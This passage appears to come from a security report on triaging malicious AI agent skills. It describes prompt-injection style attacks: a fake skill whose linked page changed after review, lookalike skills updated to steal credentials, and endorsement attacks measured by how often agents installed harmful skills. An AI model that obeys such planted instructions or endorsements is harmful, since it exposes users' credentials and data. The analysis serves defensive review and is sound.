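A malicious release of this kind would have had genuine provenance from a repository with the expected name, so even a reviewer who pinned that name would have seen nothing unusual. The permanent ID would have revealed the switch. Sigstore certificates also record this ID, so a reviewer can pin it along with the name.

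### Premise 4: endorsement carries over

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with an agent skill called brand-landingpage, which offers to design a web page for the user's brand with Google Stitch, a real design tool. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR got it into a GitHub skill repository that has about 36,000 stars and promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. Users had starred the repository for its other contents, but anyone who found the skill there would see those stars beside it.

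AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, is the only source for that number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the public evidence and found the request to add the skill, the review and the skill file on GitHub. The file was still in the repository in September, three months after AIR revealed the experiment.

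The repository's maintainer wasn't obviously careless. Hoppe points out that the skill was well written and that each of its instructions would be reasonable in an honest skill. It told agents to consult the tool's online documentation and install what was missing. The deceptive part was the documentation's address, which contained the tool's name but belonged to AIR, not Google.

The repository's stars, the maintainer's acceptance and the quality of the writing would all have made a reviewer less suspicious. The most useful warning sign was that the website the skill relied on did not belong to the owner of the product it named. A reviewer can check this without reading any code, by finding the product's official site independently and comparing the addresses. The submitter's record would also have been more relevant than the popularity of the repository that accepted the skill.

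A maintainer's endorsement covers only what the maintainer examined, which for a skill is usually the text of a single version. It would help if repositories recorded which version the maintainer read, whether they ran it, and whether they checked the pages it links to.

AI agents can make the same mistake when one skill vouches for another. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested this in a simulated environment. An agent received a request to install a harmful skill. In half of the trials, another skill that looked like an ordinary security reviewer had first produced a favourable assessment. The researchers define the effect of the endorsement as

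Δ = P(install | endorsement) − P(install | no endorsement)

They ran 401 trials per model in each condition and counted a trial only if the agent actually carried out the installation.

| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed with endorsement | Δ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5 |
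| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.2% | 25.2 |
| Average | 1.1% | 83.9% | 82.8 |

The agents almost never installed the harmful skill without an endorsement. The reviewing skill didn't install anything itself, so a scanner that examined it alone would have found little to report. The effect varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the version before it. All five models are older than the current leading models, so the percentages may not apply to the newer ones. The simulation also left out the permission rules of real agent software, which might have stopped some of the installations.

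A second test measured whether agents mistake advice for permission. It used 118 decisions about matters such as privacy, finance and staff, and an advisory skill that commented on each request without authorizing it. Across ten models, agents approved an average of 15.7% of the risky requests when given unrelated context and 34.0% after reading the strongest form of advice. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

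In all these trials, the misleading signal was a favourable statement from another component. Xie and colleagues recommend that security reviews test combinations of skills as well as single ones. A simpler precaution is to keep such statements out of the ranking. If a scanner has flagged a skill, an approval should count only if it comes from a reviewer the organization chose in advance and includes the exact fingerprint of the files. Otherwise, an attacker can publish a harmful skill together with a second one that recommends it.

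### Premise 5: what somebody checked is what will run

AIR's skill also shows how content can change after a review. Constantin reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page behind the documentation link, so agents that followed the skill's instructions read a page that neither the scanners nor the maintainer had checked. The new page was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's e-mail address, but an attacker could have asked for much more.

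The skill file itself never changed, so its fingerprint would have matched the reviewed version on every later check. A reviewer might have taken that match as proof that nothing was different, and the clean scan results would have added to the false reassurance. The useful warning sign was that the skill had the agent follow an outside page's instructions on what to install.

Links of this kind are common. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR counted more than 17,800 public AI add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. If these figures, again the company's own, are roughly right, a link alone is too weak a reason to move a skill up the queue, because most such skills are probably harmless. A link is a stronger reason when the skill also includes instructions to install software from the page, or when the page's owner has no connection to the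 product.

A reviewer can save a copy of the linked page and compare it with later versions. This catches simple changes, but a hostile server could show the original page to the reviewer and a different one to agents. Copying the documentation into the skill's folder is safer because the fingerprint then covers it, but the copy becomes outdated unless somebody maintains it.

In the lookalike campaign that Zenity uncovered on Skills.sh, the attackers changed the skills themselves after people had started using them. TechRadar reports that the later versions instructed agents to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and to send them to the attackers along with details of the machine.

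Zenity couldn't determine how many people the attack affected. The largest family had 1.7 million installs, but the available evidence doesn't show how many came after the change. The install count, like AIR's numbers, comes from a company that sells security products.

A fingerprint check would have worked well here because the text of the skills changed. An agent could refuse to run a new version until the registry has scanned it. The similar names and copied contents would have been a warning even before the attackers added anything harmful.

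| What changes after the review | Example | Does the skill's fingerprint change? | Check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page that the skill links to | AIR's experiment | No | Verify who owns the page, and keep a copy of it |
| The skill's own files | The skills Zenity found | Yes | Scan the new version before any agent runs it |

The high install counts would have made the release look safer than it was, because people had installed the harmless version and their experience was no evidence about the text that replaced it. A ranking could reduce this problem by counting only the installs since a skill last changed. But honest publishers would then lose their standing with every small correction, so a fairer rule might reset the count only when an update adds a new ability, such as running commands or contacting a new website.

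## Checking a finding against the surrounding project

A reviewer can often tell what a flagged line of code is for from the project around it, but not from the publisher's record. Clawcall is an agent skill that makes phone calls for its user. A detector blocked it because it sends an API key (a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service) over the internet, as malware that steals keys does. But clawcall sends the key to the ClawCall service, which issued it. Customers of most online services log in this way.

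In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on 591 harmless and 886 malicious skills. They examined 2,790 findings that had led a detector to block a harmless skill. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials, settings or other local data, and nearly half of those findings concerned normal use of a service.

To settle a finding that a component sends out a key, a reviewer needs to know where the key goes, who issued it and whether the component needs that service. The code usually shows the destination, and the rest of the project shows what the component is for. A weather skill has a good reason to send a weather key to a weather service, but no reason to send that service the user's GitHub token.

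### Rebuilding a package from its source

An earlier form of this check used a project's public source code to dismiss false alarms. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, built a detector called Amalfi that works as follows:

1. Classifiers trained on known malicious and harmless packages flag suspicious new releases.
2. For each flagged release, Amalfi looks for a link to a public repository and tries to find the commit that the release came from.
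3. It builds the package from that source and compares the result with the file on npm.
4. If the two match, it dismisses the alarm.

This works because attackers tend to keep malicious code out of public repositories, where somebody might notice it. The researchers knew of no malicious package that matched its public source.

However, most rebuilds fail for innocent reasons. Many packages don't link to a repository or identify the commit, and a different version of a build tool can change the output. In a one-week trial on 96,287 releases, Amalfi found 95 previously unreported malicious packages. Its best classifier also raised 1,017 false alarms, and rebuilding removed only 81 of them (8%). Most of the false alarms came on the first day. After the researchers retrained the classifier, it raised no more than 22 a day, so removing one or two was still worthwhile.

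Comparing a published component with its public source does not catch malware that an attacker has put in both. This is a serious problem for agent skills on marketplaces such as Skills.sh, where the published skill and its source are the same files, so they always match. A check for skills has to test whether the skill belongs in its repository.

### Scoring how well a skill fits its repository

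Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, developed such a check and tried it on skills that two analyzers had already flagged:

1. They selected skills that the Cisco Skill Scanner rated as high or critical risk and that a GPT-5.3 classifier gave more than three points out of five. This produced 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. They left out ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare, and skills in the top folder of a repository.
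2. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs. Data collection failed for 113, which left 2,887.
3. A language model read up to 200 lines from the SKILL.md and README files and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the repository's subject, code and documentation fitted the skill, and whether the repository looked malicious. These ratings form the codebase score.
4. They calculated a metadata score from the repository's age, size, activity, stars, forks and issues.
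5. They combined the two scores:

context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

A repository with suspicious features gets a penalty even if it fits the skill well. When a skill appears in several repositories, its final score is the average of the scores for the three most relevant ones.

The check left 15 cases, or 0.52% of the 2,887, in which the repository looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. (Security tools often contain attack code for legitimate reasons.) Checking the whole sample cost about $24, or about one cent per check. At that rate, checking all 8,153 pairs would have cost about $65, which a marketplace could easily afford.

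The 15 cases come from the model's judgement of the repository and not from a low context score. In fact, many more cases had low scores:

| Context score | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 121 | 4.2% |
| 40 to 60 | 1,373 | 47.6% |
| Above 60 | 1,393 | 48.3% |

The 15 suspicious cases scored 48.4 on average, which is in the middle group. A reviewer who started with the lowest scores would probably have read more than a hundred other cases before reaching most of them.

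Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flagged skills are in repositories whose code and documentation align with them. This figure seems too high, because a repository that the model classifies as harmless starts with 40 points for its codebase. With the average metadata score of 42.9, its context score is at least 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 42.9 = 40.9, so a skill could reach the middle group without fitting its repository at all. In the separate ratings, the repository's subject matched the skill at least moderately in 72% of cases, and its code did so in only 38.5%.

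### What the 0.52% figure supports

The result is good evidence that many of the alarms were false, but it doesn't show that the check can recognise malware. For validation, the researchers gave two reviewers 20 randomly chosen repositories. Two of the repositories were no longer available, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, there would still have been about a 5% chance of drawing 18 harmless ones. The reviewers also assessed whole repositories, so their verdicts don't show whether each finding was correct.

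The researchers didn't run a set of known malicious skills through the check, so nobody knows how many it would wrongly clear. A check that approved everything would have left 0% of the cases as suspicious, which looks even better than 0.52%. If 2% of the 2,887 cases, or 58, were really harmful, the check would have missed at least 43 of them, because it left only 15 cases as suspicious.

The figure is a share of the cases that two analyzers had flagged, so it leaves out any malicious skill that either of them missed. It also leaves out ClawHub, the target of the ClawHavoc campaign. For both reasons, it doesn't measure how common malicious skills are.

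Age and popularity helped little in identifying suspicious skills. The flagged skills came from 1,431 repositories, of which 43% had no stars and 73% were between two weeks and four months old. A random set of 1,500 skill repositories from the same mix of marketplaces was similar. The 15 suspicious cases had an average metadata score of 41.1, close to the overall average of 42.9, but their average codebase score was 51.5, compared with 65.2 overall. The suspicious cases therefore differed mainly in how well they fit the project, though part of this gap is circular, because the codebase score includes the model's assessment of whether the repository is malicious.

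Holzbauer and colleagues looked for labelled skills to test their method on but found none. Two large collections have appeared since then. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills, 703 of them from real marketplaces. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 13 public sources and includes the text of 7,500 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

These collections would make a test easier, but researchers wrote many of the malicious skills themselves, so those have no real project around them. The labels also need checking. Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills among the 703 from marketplaces, and could confirm 148 of those as malicious. They also rechecked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had reported as confirmed malware, and agreed on only 95. A fair test would need the original repositories of such skills, and some of these have probably disappeared.

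### Attackers write documentation too

Publishers control nearly everything the check reads, which is the most important objection to it. An attacker can write a README that explains why a skill needs the user's passwords. Copying a legitimate project and adding a harmful skill on the same subject is even easier. The copy would have a poor metadata score but keep the original's code and documentation. If it scored 90 for its codebase and 10 for its metadata, its overall score would be 66, which would put it in the top group. The attacker could also hide harmful code in a file that the model doesn't read.

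Holzbauer and colleagues partly address this with the penalty for suspicious repositories, and they intend the score to complement scanners. But the penalty helps only if something in the attacker's repository looks wrong. The score also depends heavily on which repository a skill is in. Among 354 skills that appeared in more than one repository, the median gap between a skill's highest and lowest codebase scores was 15 points. Averaging over three repositories reduces this effect, but a new malicious skill may exist in only one.

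Many malicious skills already come with a plausible explanation, such as the fake prerequisites in the ClawHub attacks. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, 82 of which were disguised as harmless.

Language models sometimes accept such explanations. For example, a DeepSeek model treated a fake prerequisite in a skill for summarizing YouTube videos as a normal installation step.

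In other cases the model identifies the harmful content but then dismisses it. Yang and colleagues tested a reviewer called skill-vetter with three different models. It missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those misses it had identified the harmful content but did not reject the skill. The most common reason was that the folder contained only instructions and no program to carry them out. AI-Infra-Guard, a detector that ClawHub uses, dismissed a correct finding in 324 of its 412 misses. Repository context could make this worse by giving the model more reasons to dismiss a finding.

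Giving the model less text may help. Etteib and colleagues use a small model to find the passages of a skill that attract most of its attention. A larger model then classifies only those passages, with a little of the surrounding text. This caught about as many malicious skills as giving the larger model everything, while processing only about a third as much text with that model. In most of the remaining misses, the larger model was given the harmful passage but classified it as harmless.

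### Author names and reassuring notes

Context can also change a model's verdict when it has nothing to do with the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same 435 flawed C and C++ functions, along with fixed versions, and changed only the text around them. They varied three things:

- **Author.** The prompt attributed the code either to a senior security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of security researchers, or to a newly hired junior developer.
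- **Earlier result.** It reported that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.
- **Purpose.** It mentioned either the benefit of avoiding false alarms or the damage that a missed flaw could cause.

The table shows, in percentage points, how many more of the flawed functions each model flagged with the second, more alarming version. A negative number means it flagged fewer.

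| Model | Author | Earlier result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 9.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 27.7 | 25.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | −9.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | −9.3 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 28.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 4.3 | 19.9 |

Most models flagged less code when the prompt named a senior engineer as its author. For Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, the difference came mainly from the senior engineer's name, since the junior developer's name changed their results little compared with a neutral prompt. GPT flagged more code under the senior name. Claude's average hardly changed, although it missed 12 flaws only under the senior name and 15 only under the junior one.

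The alarming versions made the models more likely to flag code but no better at telling flawed functions from fixed ones. False alarms on the fixed functions rose by about as much as correct detections. A registry that shows the publisher's name to its reviewing model may therefore get fewer findings for famous publishers without getting more accurate ones.

These were accidental flaws in isolated functions, and the models had only ten words to explain each verdict. All eight models are also older than the current leading ones. The effect may therefore differ in size for a modern model that reviews a whole skill.

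False reassurance seems to be more dangerous than a false alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models notes from a program that analyzes code. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing. In five models, false reassurance lowered the detection rate for real flaws by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

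This is a bad sign for repository checks, since a README is mostly reassuring statements. Other research is mixed. Liu and Gao cite one study in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers, and another in which deceptive comments had no significant effect on leading models.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably solve the problem. One such instruction worked well at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

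A repository check could use the same method. For clawcall, a reviewer would first ask a model where the code sends the key, without showing it the README or the publisher's name. The reviewer would then confirm from an independent source that the address belongs to ClawCall. This would treat the README as a claim to test, and its reassuring tone would have less influence on the verdict.

### Measuring both kinds of error

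Yang and colleagues show how to test whether a context-aware reviewer has become more accurate or merely more lenient. They revised skill-vetter's instructions to address the causes of both its false alarms and its misses, then tested the old and new versions on skills they hadn't used before. The reviewer reads only the skill's own folder, so the experiment doesn't test the use of repository context, but the same design would work for that.

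The table shows results for two of the three test sets, averaged over three runs. The MalSkillBench sample had 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, and SkillSafetyBench had 154 malicious and 112 harmless ones.

| Test set | Model | Malicious skills missed, old → new | Harmless skills blocked, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 |
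| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 |
| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 |

With GPT-5.4, the new instructions removed most of the false alarms and helped the reviewer catch more malicious skills, so fewer false alarms don't have to mean more missed attacks. But with Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, the reviewer blocked one fewer harmless skill and missed five more malicious ones. That would look like an improvement if you counted only false alarms.

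## Combining trust signals with content findings in one ranking

A scanner may report that a skill sends an access key to an unknown server, yet the skill comes from a ten-year-old account and has thousands of users. To decide how soon to read the skill, a reviewer has to weigh the finding against the facts about its origin. Probability theory offers a clear way to do this. Some trust scores instead add all the signals together, which can let a good reputation outweigh a serious finding.

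### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact points to harm. For a fact *F*, it is

LR = P(*F* | harmful) / P(*F* | harmless)

A ratio above 1 makes harm more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × LR

The odds are the number of harmful components for each harmless one, so odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

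Take the invented scanner from the base-rate example again, which flagged 27 harmful and 997 harmless components. Suppose this time that new publishers released 60% of the harmful ones and 15% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 for new publishers and 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47 for established ones. (The counts in the table are rounded.)

| Publisher | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
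|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 16 | 150 | 4 | 9.8% |
| Established | 11 | 847 | 0.47 | 1.3% |

Dropping the established group would remove 84% of the findings, but also 40% of the harmful components. Ranking that group lower only delays the discovery of those components, provided somebody reads to the end of the queue. A reviewer with time for 120 findings would catch about 12 harmful components by starting with new publishers, compared with three by reviewing in random order.

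A ratio of 4 is realistic. In the PyPI data that Samaana and colleagues collected, 54% of malicious packages and 13% of harmless ones had no valid author e-mail address, a ratio of about 4.2. The ratio would probably be lower for ordinary packages, whose records are less tidy than those of popular ones.

Attackers can change the ratio by switching to old accounts, which they can buy, steal or prepare in advance.

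| Harmful components from new publishers | Likelihood ratio | Harmful components in the first 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 12 |
| 15% | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

At 15%, the signal does not improve the ranking. If attackers stop using new accounts, the ranking is worse than a random order, because the reviewer spends all 120 readings on components from honest new accounts.

### Combining several facts

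Likelihood ratios from different facts can be multiplied. Suppose a finding such as a script that downloads and runs a hidden program is 20 times as common among harmful flagged components as among harmless ones. If a component with this finding comes from an established publisher, its odds of being harmful are 27 / 997 × 0.47 × 20 = 0.25, or a probability of about 20%. It ranks well above a component from a new publisher with an ordinary finding (9.8%), even though its publisher's reputation lowers its odds.

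Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the facts are independent among harmful components and also among harmless ones. Facts about origin often aren't. Suppose the ratio for having few downloads is 3. Multiplying it by the 4 for a new publisher gives 12 and a probability of 25%. But if everything by new publishers has few downloads, the second fact adds nothing and the correct figure is still 9.8%. The same mistake happens when a scanner's result already reflects the publisher's age and the ranking counts it again.

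With enough labelled examples, a reviewer can avoid this by measuring the ratio for each combination of facts. Logistic regression, which the clone detector SkillReuse uses, needs fewer examples because it fits all the weights together. Either way, the examples should be components that the scanner flagged, because a fact can be rare among harmless components in general but common among the harmless ones the scanner flags.

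Findings also need weights measured from data. The table shows likelihood ratios calculated from the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues published, with the registry's own verdicts as labels.

| Scanner | Malicious skills it flagged | Other skills it flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 72.8% | 7.5% | 9.6 |
| Static rules | 12.6% | 6.6% | 1.9 |
| SkillSpector | 6.8% | 48.8% | 0.14 |

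A SkillSpector alarm made a malicious verdict less likely. SkillSpector mostly flags excessive authority and poor disclosure, which are common in legitimate skills. A ranking that adds one point per alarm would therefore be a poor way to find malware. The exact ratios are uncertain because the model that gave the verdicts had seen the scanner results, so the ratios partly reflect how much weight it gave each scanner.

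Popularity has a ratio close to 1. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skills on ClawHub and SkillsMP. On ClawHub, 4.6% of the least-downloaded group and 2.0% of the most-downloaded group showed signs of malice, giving ratios of about 1.3 and 0.55. On SkillsMP, the rate showed no trend with stars, and the ratios were all between about 0.9 and 1.1. Popularity deserves little weight because it is such a weak signal, especially when attackers can buy it.

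### The SkillFortify score

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, introduces SkillFortify, an open-source scanner that also calculates a trust score:

1. Rate the skill from 0 to 1 on provenance *p* (a verified author and signature), behaviour *b* (the result of code analysis), community *c* (use, age and reviews) and history *h* (past security incidents).
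2. Calculate *T* = 0.3*p* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*h*.
3. If the skill depends on other skills, directly or indirectly, multiply *T* by the lowest *T* among them.
4. Multiply the result by e^(−0.01*d*), where *d* is the number of days since the last update. This halves the score every 69 days. An update starts the count again.
5. Assign a level: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.5 and "formally verified" from 0.75.

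The table applies this to two skills that have just been updated and have no dependencies.

| Skill | *p* | *b* | *c* | *h* | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical violations, otherwise perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Community verified |
| Unsigned and unused, with clean code and record | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Community verified |

The first skill ranks higher despite the worst possible result in code analysis. The second gets the same label although nobody has used it. Bhardwaj suggests that a company could require at least this level for skills in production. That policy would admit both skills. SkillFortify reports its findings separately, so a company that also reads them would notice the violations.

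Different weights would help only partly. Behaviour would need a weight above 0.75 to put the first skill in the lowest level, which leaves less than 0.25 for everything else. With the current weights, a skill with a behaviour rating of 0.2 and perfect ratings elsewhere also scores 0.76 and gets the top label, "formally verified". In any weighted sum, including the repository context score by Holzbauer and colleagues, high ratings can offset a low one.

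Multiplying by the weakest dependency's score is a sensible precaution, but it passes the same problem on to dependent skills. An otherwise perfect skill scores 0.7 if it depends on the first skill in the table, which is dangerous, and only 0.5 if it depends on the second, which is harmless.

The score's decay over time can also mislead. A skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.14 after 180 days without an update and gets the label "unsigned", even if it has a valid signature. The lower score may be a reasonable warning about unpatched flaws, but it is a poor guide to malware, because an attacker who takes over an account publishes a new release, which resets the decay. Waiting periods work better against such attacks because they treat the newest releases as the riskiest.

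### What the monotonicity theorem guarantees

Bhardwaj proves that the score is monotonic, meaning that better evidence never lowers it. If one or more of the four ratings rise and none falls, the score changes by

Σ *w*ᵢ(*T*ᵢ′ − *T*ᵢ) ≥ 0

where *w*ᵢ are the weights and *T*ᵢ and *T*ᵢ′ are the old and new ratings. Every term is zero or positive, so the sum is too. The result also holds after step 3 as long as the dependencies' scores stay the same.

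This guarantee is useful to publishers, since signing a skill or fixing a flaw can't lower their scores. But the theorem doesn't ensure that the ratings are correct, or that harmful skills score lower than harmless ones. It also applies to fake evidence, so if an attacker buys users and reviews that raise the community rating, the score can't fall in response. A ranking based on likelihood ratios could instead treat a sudden jump in popularity as suspicious.

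The scanner was tested on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, but the trust score wasn't, so nobody knows how well the score separates the two groups. Bhardwaj did track the scores of ten invented skills over 20 steps and confirmed that they never fell when the evidence improved, which follows from the algebra. In another test, with 100 random sets of weights, the choice of weights mattered most for skills with mixed signals, such as clean code from an unverified author, where a reviewer most needs help.

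### Gates, separate scores and queue order

A hard gate is a rule that trust can't override. For example, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the ClawHub registry rejects any skill containing compiled Python files, whoever published it. One of the registry's scanners, Tencent's A.I.G, can't inspect these files, and the rule applies until Tencent fixes the problem. Similarly, the security service Superagent rates any MCP server it can't finish scanning as dangerous.

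Gates work well for a few narrow conditions, such as an exact match with known malware. Broad gates would again raise too many alarms. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that VirusTotal flagged, it would have blocked 5,225 skills, of which the registry judged only 150 malicious and 1,847 clean. A gate on all "critical" findings would have blocked harmless skills in the scientific library that Kassis and colleagues maintain.

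A softer gate limits what a program may do without a person's approval. In the system that Pandey and colleagues use, a person has to approve any reduction in a verdict's severity. Increases normally take effect automatically, but those that come only from a pattern known to cause false alarms also wait for review. Trust can then help a reviewer decide to clear a skill, but it can't clear the skill without the reviewer's approval.

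An allow-list does the opposite of a gate. *ConfuGuard*, which detects lookalike package names, uses one to clear flagged packages from approved organizations. This and other metadata rules together reduced false positives from 77% to 13%, a larger improvement than the one Li and colleagues cite. The rule makes sense for lookalike names, but *ConfuGuard* does not cover attacks that take over legitimate packages. If a reviewer used the same list to clear malware findings, a malicious release from an approved organization's stolen account would pass.

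Other tools report trust and security separately. HOL's scanner for agent plugins gives each plugin a quality grade and a separate record of its trust evidence. According to HOL's *Trust provenance guide*, this separation prevents a package from looking safe just because its metadata is tidy. Superagent's *Agent skills* describes a similar display with one score each for identity, behaviour and content. Separate scores make conflicts visible, but someone still has to decide which skill to read first.

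The third option is to use trust only to order the queue. A finding puts a component in the queue, and facts about its origin determine its place there. The table shows how each method would treat the two skills from the SkillFortify example.

| Method | Critical violations, otherwise perfect | Unsigned and unused, with clean code and record |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores 0.7 | Scores 0.5 |
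| Gate on critical violations | Blocked until someone reads it | Passes |
| Separate scores | Strong origin, failed code analysis | Weak origin, clean code analysis |
| Queue order only | In the queue, but perhaps near the end | Not in the queue |

A registry can combine these methods by applying a few gates first, ordering the remaining findings by likelihood, and showing the reviewer the separate scores. The choice of method matters much less than whether a low place in the queue means a delay or no review at all. *SkillSieve* (2026), a scanner that checks skills in stages, discards a skill at the first stage only if it scores below 0.3, because later stages can't recover a discarded skill. The lowest-scoring malicious skill in its data scored 0.35, so even this cautious threshold leaves a margin of only 0.05 for new kinds of attack.

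A reviewer who doesn't have time to read the whole queue can set aside some readings for findings picked at random from near the end. In the invented example, the reviewer might read 100 findings from new publishers and 20 from established ones. This would catch about 10 harmful components instead of 12, but the reviewer would gradually learn how much malware comes from established publishers and whether attackers have started to use older accounts.

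### Likelihood of malice and possible damage

So far the ranking considers only how likely a component is to be harmful. It should also consider how much damage the component could do. A simple way to combine the two is

priority = probability of harm × possible damage

Suppose two skills are flagged. One comes from a new publisher and can only reformat text, so its possible damage is scored as 1. The other comes from an established publisher but can read passwords and send data over the internet, so its possible damage is scored as 20. Multiplying these scores by the probabilities in the first table gives priorities of 0.098 × 1 = 0.098 and 0.013 × 20 = 0.26. The reviewer should read the second skill first, although it is much less likely to be malicious.

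A publisher's good reputation can lower the probability of harm, but not the possible damage. A skill with access to passwords is just as powerful when an honest person publishes it. If somebody steals that person's account, or a web page tricks the agent into misusing the skill, the damage could be the same as with a malicious publisher.

Pandey and colleagues gave each skill a verdict on malicious intent and a separate exposure level, which depends on what the skill can reach and on factors such as how independently it acts.

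| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) had a benign verdict. Reviewers who look only for malice would ignore them. Most probably need no more than a clear warning or tighter permissions, but some combinations deserve a closer look. For instance, 397 skills could both read credentials and contact the network, which is few enough for people to review by hand.

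Popular skills tended to have more exposure, probably because more useful skills do more. On SkillsMP, the share of skills with notable exposure or a related finding rose from 35.5% in the group with the fewest stars to 42.6% in the group with the most. On ClawHub, it rose from 62.4% to 69.6% as downloads increased. Treating popularity as a sign of safety would move some of the most powerful skills down the risk ranking.

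A reviewer also can't rely on publishers to describe what their skills can do, and has to estimate the possible damage from the skill's files. Only 770 of 6,061 skills listed any tools that the agent may use without asking, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do.

Metano Labs, which employs several of the researchers, builds and operates the scanner that produced these figures, and no third party has evaluated it. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, the verdict was the same 84% of the time, so the numbers near the thresholds are uncertain. The large gap between the numbers of powerful and malicious skills is more reliable. The researchers also read in full 140 randomly chosen skills rated benign and found no missed threats.

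ClawHub also displays two ratings. According to OpenClaw, the risk level describes how much power a skill has, while the audit status is guidance on what to do about the result. A skill that publishes posts might have medium risk and the status "Review" only because it can act through the user's account. The two ratings aren't fully separate, since severe findings or signs of malice can also raise the risk level to high.

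### How ClawHub uses origin

Trust signals can flag a component even when no scanner does. Koc and colleagues counted 206 malicious verdicts by ClawHub, of which 50 (24.3%) rested on provenance, metadata and moderation history without any positive scanner result. If ClawHub had used these signals only to rank scanner findings, none of the 50 would have entered the queue.

A component's origin should therefore also be able to put it in the queue. The signal has to be specific, because only 0.16% of the 31,853 skills with no positive scanner result were judged malicious. A link to an account that has published confirmed malware would be a good reason to add a skill, but adding every skill from a new account would add far too many.

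Some of the 50 verdicts may be wrong, since a language model produced nearly all of the registry's verdicts. "Malicious" can also mean that a skill breaks the registry's rules. One skill was labelled malicious for openly promoting ways to get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, though it might not harm the person who installs it.

The registry marked the Roku skill as suspicious because it poorly disclosed its control channels, even though its author is a known OpenClaw maintainer. This is only one case, but the verdict was right because the maintainer's identity makes malice less likely but doesn't fix the skill's access control.

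ClawHub also watches how publishers behave. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lists warning signs such as hundreds of nearly identical skills, inflated download counts and new accounts that replace banned ones. It notes that these signs don't prove abuse and only help the registry decide what to review.

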